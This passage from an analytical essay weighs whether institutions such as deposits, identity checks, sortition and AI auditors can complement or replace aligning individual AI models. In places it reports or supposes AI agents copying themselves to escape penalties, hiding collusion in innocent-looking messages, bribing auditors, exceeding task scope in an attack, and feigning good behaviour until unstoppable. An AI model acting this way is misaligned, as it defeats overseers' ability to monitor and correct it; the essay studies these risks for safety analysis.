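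They would also require a deposit before an agent takes on high-risk work. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the money would go to the victim or an insurance pool. Each copy of an agent would need its own deposit, so copying would no longer make the penalty meaningless. But the deposit has to be large if the overseer often misses cheating. If cheating earns $1,000 and the overseer catches one case in five, the deposit must be at least $5,000, which could keep small, honest businesses out.

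A deposit also deters only agents that are trying to protect their owners' money. The agents in the market experiment had instructions to maximise profit, which the fines reduced. Pierucci and colleagues say that institutions can make compliance the best choice whatever an agent's goals are, but this holds only for goals that the institution can frustrate. An agent trying to copy itself to an outside server might consider any fine worth paying. Stopping it would require a barrier it can't bypass, such as restricted network access.

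Deposits could still work indirectly, because an owner who keeps losing them has a good reason to replace the agent. Replacing the agent would be enough for overcharging or spam, where a victim can get the money back, but it would come too late if the agent's first serious offence did irreversible harm.

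## Floods of text, fake participants and uniform opinion

Tomašev and colleagues propose identities and deposits for agents in a controlled market. Most public consultations, courts and petitions have no such controls, and anyone can use an AI model to write submissions. This is a problem for the target claim, because the processes through which the public might steer AI could become less reliable as AI improves.

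### When writing in costs almost nothing

Objecting to a proposed regulation used to take an evening, so many opponents never wrote in. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that public bodies rely on this effort to keep submissions to a number their staff can read. AI makes submissions much easier to write, but staff still have to read them, and many agencies are legally required to process whatever arrives. People who expect a flood of submissions also have a reason to send more themselves so that officials don't overlook them, which slows the process for everyone.

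This can happen even when every model behaves as intended. A model that helps a tenant write a good objection to a planning application is behaving well, and if 40,000 other people are having similar conversations, nothing in this one shows it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues assume that the models are aligned, so their argument directly supports the claim that collective intelligence is a complement to aligning individual systems. Flooding can also happen without AI. After the 2020 US election, activists sent so many requests for public records that Maricopa County in Arizona had to divert staff from running elections to finding documents.

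In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) started with 2,288 services in 12 countries and identified 84 recent cases in which officials or another reputable source blamed AI for a surge in demand. Some German social courts, for example, attribute most of a 55 per cent rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims, and some letters to the courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. In 87 per cent of the cases, people used AI to write the text with little effort and generally handled the rest of the process themselves. Submissions became longer or more complex in 90 per cent of the cases and more numerous in 60 per cent.

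An official who blames AI may be wrong, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed. Schmitz and colleagues make no causal claims. They describe the strain so far as moderate, though they probably missed cases in which nobody had publicly blamed AI.

Some of the extra demand is legitimate, because the effort of writing kept out people with good cases as well as bad ones. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people who represent themselves in US federal courts, found that judges more often dismissed complaints that appeared to be AI-written. But the paper doesn't recommend a ban, because AI may help some people win remedies they could not otherwise have pursued.

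The political scientist David Altman expects similar trouble with ballot initiatives, in which citizens collect signatures to force a public vote. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026), he argues that AI could make these votes cheaper and more frequent by drafting the laws and finding likely supporters. His main example is a fictional case set in 2029.

### Fees, limits and filters

Governments can respond quickly by making it harder to take part. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a consultation on energy policy. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to stop most floods. But a fee deters poor people more than rich ones, and it doesn't prevent a single letter from running to 4,000 pages.

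A limit on submissions is fairer if organisers can tell people apart. Science faces the same problem, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) reports that the research archive arXiv now allows each person two submissions a month. A government that wanted a similar limit would need a reliable way to identify people. More than 100 jurisdictions have some kind of digital identity system, but their quality varies greatly.

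Filtering out AI-written text is less promising. Suppose a consultation receives 1,000 genuine submissions and 9,000 that one campaign generated. If a filter catches 90 per cent of the generated ones and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the genuine ones, officials are left with 950 genuine submissions and 900 generated ones, and 50 genuine submissions are discarded. Real filters may do worse, because paraphrasing and light editing make AI text harder to detect. Many genuine participants also use AI to help them write, so even a filter that detected AI text perfectly would exclude some of the people the consultation was for.

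Agencies could instead use AI to sort and summarise everything they receive, which may be the only practical way to cope with very large volumes. In 21 of Schmitz and colleagues' cases, governments had introduced AI tools, mostly for a single step. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that a biased sorting system could determine whose views reach officials.

### Faking a majority

In October 2023, the UK government asked the public about restricting disposable vapes as part of a consultation on smoking. Its health department classed 90,835 of the 118,756 responses, or 76 per cent, as the work of bots, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). Nearly all of these responses opposed the restrictions, while four in five of the remaining respondents supported them.

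If all 27,921 remaining respondents had answered that question, with 80 per cent in favour and the rest against, about 16,750 fake objections would have cancelled out the majority. The bots sent more than five times that number. The attempt failed because the department noticed the suspect responses and left them out of its analysis.

Bowthorpe (2026), in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*, attributes the responses to AI, but a much simpler program could have sent them. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), the flagged responses contained only multiple-choice answers, and all but two answered just three questions. The researchers could not verify the department's classification or identify the sender. The case is good evidence that somebody will try to fake a majority in a consultation, but we can learn little from it about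 what AI adds. Bots that completed the whole form in varied language would presumably have been much harder to spot.

Participation can be faked without bots. Until September 2026, people who attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov, the US government's consultation website, could say that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that figure to its public total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe a test in which they raised one total from 310 to over a million. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about government grants, when the true number was about 164,000.

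Officials can protect themselves by not treating a consultation as a vote. US law doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive (Marcum and Paine, 2026, *How Many Comments is a Lot?*), and it focuses more on the substance of distinct arguments. Under that approach, 10,000 versions of one argument count for no more than one. But officials still have to go through all 10,000 to find out whether any contains something new.

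### Swarms of AI personas

Crude bots are often detectable because they behave alike. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a more sophisticated threat, the malicious AI swarm, which it defines as a set of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared aims while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little supervision and can operate across platforms.

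A swarm of fake personas could make an opinion seem popular among unconnected people. This is persuasive because people take cues from what others believe, and agreement among people who reached the same view independently is usually good evidence. The personas could also pose as members of opposing camps, which would be a particular problem for bridging systems such as Community Notes that rely on agreement between opponents.

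Most of this is still a prediction. Schroeder and colleagues report that deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They also describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people read, apparently so that AI companies will train models on the text. Neither example shows a swarm of autonomous personas winning over a community. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on the risks in Africa, presents this as a plausible scenario.

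Past campaigns give some reason to doubt that the effect will be large. During Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. AI makes messages cheaper and better targeted, but they still work only if people read and believe them. Schroeder and colleagues accept that the harm will depend on how platforms work, and that growing public distrust of unverified content could limit it. But distrust can also lead people to dismiss genuine opponents as bots.

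### Checking who is taking part

*Proof of personhood* shows that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account. An organiser could check this with identity documents, biometric scans or meetings in person. With suitable cryptography, people could prove they are on a register without revealing their names, so a dissident could stay anonymous and still have only one vote.

However, millions of internet users have no identification, and many people would reasonably refuse to give a website a biometric scan. If the protection for anonymity failed, activists and whistleblowers could be in danger. Criminals can also take over verified accounts, and some owners might sell access. If access cost $10 an account, the 16,750 fake objections in the vaping example would cost $167,500, which a well-funded campaign could afford. Proof of personhood would therefore make a fake majority more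 expensive but not impossible. It also can't show whether the person behind an account wrote or even read the submission.

A website could instead give more weight to accounts with a good *reputation*, such as a long record of useful contributions. This would limit the influence of new fake accounts, but also of genuine newcomers. Agents could also build up good records over time. Schroeder and colleagues fear that platforms will fall back on fame and follower counts, which would give ordinary people less of a voice.

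*Provenance records* are signed data about where a text, image or recording came from. They could help expose a forged recording of a minister. They are less useful in a consultation, because a correctly signed comment may still be one of a thousand that the same organisation paid for. Treating unsigned material as suspect would also penalise people whose devices don't produce the records.

Platforms can look for coordination instead of checking individuals, but honest campaigns coordinate too. A trade union that asks its members to write in on the same day may produce much the same pattern as a swarm of fake participants.

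Drawing participants by lot offers a different kind of protection, because an impostor can take part only if invited. Suppose a country has 20 million phone numbers and the organisers text 200,000 of them at random. Someone who controls 1,000 numbers can expect 10 invitations, but might be able to cast 1,000 votes in an open poll.

This protection weakens if few genuine people reply. Suppose the impostor controls 100,000 numbers and accepts all 1,000 invitations sent to them, while everyone else replies at the rate of just under 1 per cent seen in Taiwan. More than a third of the volunteers would then be fake. Organisers would need to check identities before filling the seats, but this is far easier for a few hundred people than for a whole electorate. The drawback of choosing so few people is that nearly everyone else has no direct part in the decision.

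### When people ask the same models

Genuine participants can also lose their independence without anyone trying to deceive them. Training on human feedback favours answers that raters find acceptable, which narrows the range of what models write. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that people who rely on a few similar models may come to agree because of the models' tendencies rather than shared evidence. A bias shared by AI assistants is harder to notice than one in a newspaper, because conversations with an assistant are private, while a newspaper's rivals can read it and object.

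A bias too small for any individual to notice can still matter to a group. Suppose 1,000 people estimate what a policy will cost, and their independent errors have a standard deviation of 10 per cent. The errors mostly cancel out, so the average is typically wrong by about 0.3 per cent. If everyone first consults a model that pushes their estimates up by 2 per cent, the average will be about 2 per cent too high, however many people take part.

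There is reasonable evidence that AI makes writing more alike. In an experiment by Padmakumar and He (2024), people who wrote essays with a model trained on human feedback produced more similar essays than people who wrote alone. The model's sentences caused most of the similarity, and the parts people wrote themselves were as varied as essays written alone. In a study of 118 people in India and the United States, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) found that AI writing suggestions moved the Indian participants towards Western styles. Peer review may have a similar problem. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an estimate that AI wrote 21 per cent of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, so reviewers who seem to agree independently may have used the same model.

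Similar wording doesn't prove that people's opinions have converged. Experiments on persuasion measure opinions more directly, and they show that talking with an AI can change them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite a study of 900 people by Salvi and colleagues (2025), in which access to personal details helped GPT-4 raise the odds of agreement by more than 80 per cent. If the chance of agreement started at 50 per cent, an 80 per cent increase in the odds would raise it to about 64 per cent.

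In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in the UK. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point to the average change in opinion, and training a model specifically to persuade had a larger effect. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

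Some effects last longer, and they aren't always harmful. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and it had not recovered two months later.

These experiments used models instructed to persuade, usually in a single conversation. Most everyday assistants have no such instructions, but people consult them repeatedly. The combined effect could be larger or smaller than in the experiments, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet studied it across a whole population.

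The effect could go the other way, because models often agree with whoever is using them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering. If assistants mostly confirm what their users already think, opposing groups will become more entrenched and find it harder to reach common ground.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want public bodies to run several models and compare their answers. This would catch some quirks of a single model, but different companies' models share many mistakes. Organisers could also ask participants to write down their own views before they consult any AI system, though some will already have asked an assistant at home.

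### Which processes are most exposed?

| Process | Too much text | Fake participants | Uniform opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultation | High, because someone has to read it all | High if officials count responses, lower if they judge arguments | High, because many people may use AI to write |
| Online vote | Low, because software counts the votes | High without identity checks | Moderate, because people may ask AI how to vote |
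| Group drawn by lot | Low, because the organisers limit the numbers | Low if organisers check identities | Moderate, because members study the same material |

The ratings for online votes are based on people choosing between fixed options. A tool such as Polis also accepts written statements, so it needs moderators and is more exposed to floods of text.

Groups drawn by lot do best overall, but they are small, and 100 members are much easier to persuade than a nation. Organisers may therefore need to keep members' names private until the group has finished. A biased handbook or AI-written summary would also reach every member at once. Meeting in person and questioning experts who disagree with one another should help, because members can hear objections that a single source left out.

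Combining the processes would address some of their weaknesses. An open consultation could collect arguments without counting them, and a group drawn by lot could then decide which are convincing. But someone would have to reduce perhaps 100,000 submissions to a document that 100 people can read. If an AI model did this, its tendencies would influence which arguments the group saw.

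## Could collective arrangements replace the alignment of individual models?

The replacement claim is that good collective arrangements could keep people safe even if nobody manages to align the individual models. However, an assembly that relies on an AI summary needs a model that summarises fairly, and a market with an AI overseer needs an overseer that enforces the rules. Hardly anyone defends the claim in full, and the closest defence comes from researchers who think that intelligence was never individual.

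### The case for aligning institutions

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) that every earlier leap in intelligence was social. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let each generation build on the last, and writing let institutions outlast their members. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding the economy he helped run. They expect AI to continue this pattern, with billions of agents that copy themselves, divide up tasks and work with people in changing teams.

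Some researchers compare training on human feedback to a parent correcting a child, and say such training can't scale to billions of agents. They propose *institutional alignment* instead, which means controlling agents through lasting roles, norms and checks. A courtroom, for example, works because everyone knows what a judge, an attorney and a jury must do, whoever fills those roles.

Part of their evidence comes from inside single models. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and to comparable chat models. They used an AI judge to look for signs of conversation in the working. After adjusting for the length of the working, DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than its chat counterpart to ask itself questions and answer them, and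 21 points more likely to switch to another point of view.

In causal tests on smaller models, strengthening an internal feature linked to expressions of surprise in conversation made one model more accurate. Other models began producing self-questioning text when training rewarded only correct, properly formatted answers. Models first trained on examples of dialogue also improved faster than models trained on monologues, especially early in training.

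This is decent evidence that internal argument helps a model reach correct answers, but it is weak evidence about alignment. All the voices come from the same trained model, so if training gave the model a bad goal, every voice may share it. The finding could even count against relying on groups, since a model that can debate internally has less need of a group.

The argument about scale also needs some care, because training one model shapes every agent that runs on it. A billion agents might run on only five models. Rare failures are the harder problem. If each agent takes 100 actions a day and one action in a million goes seriously wrong, there will be 100,000 serious failures a day. Großmann likewise argues that near-perfect alignment may not be good enough at this scale. Society would need something like courts and insurers to handle the remaining failures. But if one action in a thousand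 went wrong, these institutions would face 100 million cases a day, so they can cope only if the training has already worked fairly well.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler had earlier described a world suited to institutional control in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that very capable AI need not be a single agent with long-term goals. Companies could automate almost everything, including AI research, with many separate services, each with a limited task, budget and time. For example, one system could propose plans for a bridge, several others with different training could look for faults, and people could choose a plan. A faulty service could do only limited damage, and collusion among varied critics would be difficult. The patchwork hypothesis starts from a similar picture.

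Demand has partly favored broader agents instead, because many users want one that can run a whole project. Evans and colleagues themselves point to OpenClaw, software for building multi-purpose agents that persist on a computer, as an early glimpse of the future. Such an agent has few of the limits that Drexler relied on.

Evans and colleagues also stop well short of full replacement. They want people to stay in the loop, and they want work on institutions to match work on agents, not replace it. The checks they propose include government AI systems that audit private ones, such as a labour department's system that examines a company's hiring software for bias. They say these auditors would need "explicitly invested values" such as transparency and due process. Somebody would have to instil those values and make sure they lasted, which is individual alignment. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues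 (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, also favour many centres of oversight, but they say explicitly that their programme doesn't replace work on safety.

### A system that no institution could hold

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that no institution could control a misaligned AI system much more capable than people. Developers train AI systems instead of writing them line by line, so in their view developers can't choose precisely which goals a system ends up with. A very capable system with unwanted goals would have good reason to behave well until nobody could stop it. They say people can predict that such a system would win without predicting how, just as a beginner can expect to lose to a chess champion without foreseeing the champion's moves.

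Institutions usually control people by noticing misconduct, punishing it and learning from the cases they missed. All three methods could fail against a highly capable misaligned AI system. Its overseers might not understand what it was doing, it might escape punishment by copying itself elsewhere, and the first case they missed could be so catastrophic that they had no chance to learn from it. By contrast, the fishing communities Ostrom studied could survive a few bad seasons while they improved their rules.

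A common reply is that people already live with superhuman agents, namely firms and states. No individual could build an airliner, and nobody fully controls a large corporation, yet courts, rivals and voters keep most corporations within bounds. Yudkowsky has long rejected this comparison.

People do a firm's thinking, at human speed. A firm can't make ten thousand copies of its best engineer, and it can't easily hide a crime from the employees who carry it out, any of whom might refuse or go to the police.

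Adding more people also helps less on some tasks than on others. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote with advice from a few young experts, in 62 moves. But the game was close, and Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into another, so the voters together played far better than nearly all of them could have played alone. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) goes further and suggests that a large enough group of ordinary agents could in theory match a lone "super-agent" with perfect knowledge, though the voters in this game did not match even one human champion.

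Whether a misaligned system can be restrained depends heavily on how capable it is relative to whatever might restrain it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart." If one company's system went wrong, rivals' systems might be capable enough to help contain it.

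However, the size of a few months' lead depends on how fast capability grows. If some measure of capability doubles every year, a three-month lead makes one system 19 per cent more capable than the other. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes it eight times as capable. Such rapid growth is a real concern because, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), leading developers believe that AI is starting to speed up its own development.

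Rival AI systems might not side with people. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that 20 superintelligent systems with different goals would naturally cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. Nobody can test this directly. In Anthropic's experiments with conflicting instructions, some agents settled their conflict by giving up on what their users had asked for, but those agents were far weaker than the systems Yudkowsky has in mind.

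Großmann quotes MIRI's view that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until somebody solves alignment. Stopping would itself be an enormous collective arrangement, since every country able to develop AI would have to comply. MIRI evidently thinks institutions could prevent a disaster, provided they act before anyone builds a dangerous system.

### Institutions need some trustworthy members

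Institutions can fail with much less capable members too. Suppose seven AI auditors vote on whether another system has broken the rules, and any untrustworthy auditor always votes to cover up the offence. The table shows how often untrustworthy auditors would form a majority.

| Chance that any one auditor is untrustworthy | Seven auditors that fail independently | Seven copies of one auditor |
|---|---|---|
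| 10% | 0.3% | 10% |
| 30% | 13% | 30% |
| 60% | 71% | 60% |

As with the jury theorem, a panel of independent auditors beats a single auditor only if each is probably trustworthy. Good arrangements can therefore make up for imperfect alignment, but only if the individual models are already somewhat aligned. Some networks face even stricter limits. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that if faulty members can tell different colleagues different things, and messages carry no unforgeable signatures, the honest members can be sure of reaching agreement only if they make up more than two-thirds of the group. A group of seven can therefore tolerate two faulty members but not three.

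A defender of institutional alignment could reply that checks and balances rely on opposing interests rather than virtue. An auditor that cares only about its fee will still expose cheating if it is rewarded for each case. But suppose cheating earns a firm's agent $100, and the auditor gets $20 for reporting it. The agent can offer the auditor $50 to keep quiet, and both gain. To prevent this, the reward would have to exceed $100, or somebody would have to detect the bribe. Detection may be difficult, because AI agents can hide their coordination inside innocent-looking messages, as shown in work by Motwani and colleagues (2024) that Großmann cites. Someone honest also has to check that the auditor's reports are true before paying for them.

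People could fill that role as long as they can follow what the agents are doing. Evans and colleagues doubt that people always can. They write that without AI auditors, the US financial regulator would be sending business graduates with spreadsheets to catch collusion between AI trading systems. If people need AI auditors to understand the evidence, the institution depends on those auditors being aligned.

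Using several copies of one model doesn't solve this, as the last column of the table shows. The same flaw can lead all the copies to miss or excuse the same offence, even if they don't conspire. In the attack on Hugging Face, an agent cited its peers' example but, according to Großmann, had also recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task.

Using models from different companies helps, but Kohli's nine models were worth only about two independent votes, based on their mistakes on a language test. Nobody has measured how often models from different companies would share a bad goal, but some overlap seems likely because they learn from similar text by similar methods.

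In *La explosión de inteligencia que se va a calcificar*, a reply to Evans and colleagues, Lerer predicts that institutions made up of agents will repeat the pathologies of human ones. They could also have problems of their own, because agents may lack the variety that judges with different upbringings bring to a human court.

### Can institutions keep up?

A well-designed institution is little use if it arrives too late.

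| Decision | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Taiwan's online assembly to its anti-fraud law | 4 months |
| Irish assembly's vote on abortion to the referendum | 13 months |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | More than 3 years |

Taiwan's government already wanted its law, so four months is close to the best case. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before it passed. If a law takes three years to pass, a company that releases a new model every four months will have released nine by then.

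In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that models could hardly write a usable line of code four years earlier but now did most of the programming at the leading developers. He warned that AI could change completely in the several years Congress can take to act. By September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) described progress as drastically faster since about the summer and called for a slowdown so that work on preventing risks could catch up. Amodei runs one of the companies setting that pace, so he has some control over the problem he describes.

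Existing institutions can act much faster. Anthropic, for example, disabled two models within hours of the US government's order in June 2026. Automatic penalties, like those in the market experiment, can take effect as quickly as the agents act. Some laws, such as a rule that makes companies pay for damage their agents cause, also don't need updating for each new model. The speed objection is most serious for institutions that don't exist yet and for questions that need careful public discussion, and both conditions apply to Landemore's proposed global assembly.

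### Two companies discuss a limit

Collective decisions could also slow the technology down and give institutions more time. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. He suggested measuring progress by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as one choosing among four equally likely continuations. Companies would agree not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

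OpenAI's leaders backed the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same day, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would include outside audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself, but he still considered a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September.

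Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. A limit based on perplexity would be easy to game and could push companies to do more reinforcement learning.

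The two rivals went from a proposal to published data in less than two weeks, but they had not agreed on any limit, and the public had no vote. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already questioned whether the industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

Outside checks were also incomplete. The evaluation organisation METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, though METR was free to say so. In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* said that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds of AI, but that the company didn't yet know how to design a process for this.

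OpenAI's proposed limits would loosen as safety and alignment techniques improved, so they would give researchers more time to align models without making that work unnecessary. OpenAI also doesn't think alignment would be enough, warning that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Both positions fit the view that collective arrangements complement alignment much better than the view that they could replace it.

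### When each side would be right

The disagreement comes down largely to four conditions.

| Condition | Institutions could do most of the work if | Individual alignment is indispensable if |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Many systems compete, and none is essential | One system, or a few that cooperate, control most of what matters |
| Spread of capability | Other systems and people can together restrain any one system | One system can defeat all the others |
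| Independence | Checkers rarely share the flaws of the systems they check | Most systems share flaws or can collude |
| Time | Harm appears early and people can reverse it | The first serious failure is permanent, or comes before institutions can respond |

Institutions need all four conditions at once. A hundred competing systems offer little protection if they share a flaw, and independent checkers can't do much about a system far beyond their understanding. In late 2026, the leading US companies were close in capability, which helps keep it spread out, but their models probably weren't independent enough, and laws changed much more slowly than the technology.

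Policy can improve some of these conditions, though it sometimes worsens others. Competition increases the number of systems but also encourages companies to rush. A shared limit on capability would give people more time and could stop one system from getting far ahead, but companies and governments would have to trust the inspections for compliance.

The answer also depends on the kind of harm. Institutions can often detect price-fixing or biased hiring, compensate the victims and change the rules, so they could tolerate quite a few badly aligned agents. But if a system could escape and copy itself beyond anyone's control, they might be unable to correct the failure afterward, so the alignment of that one system would matter a great deal.
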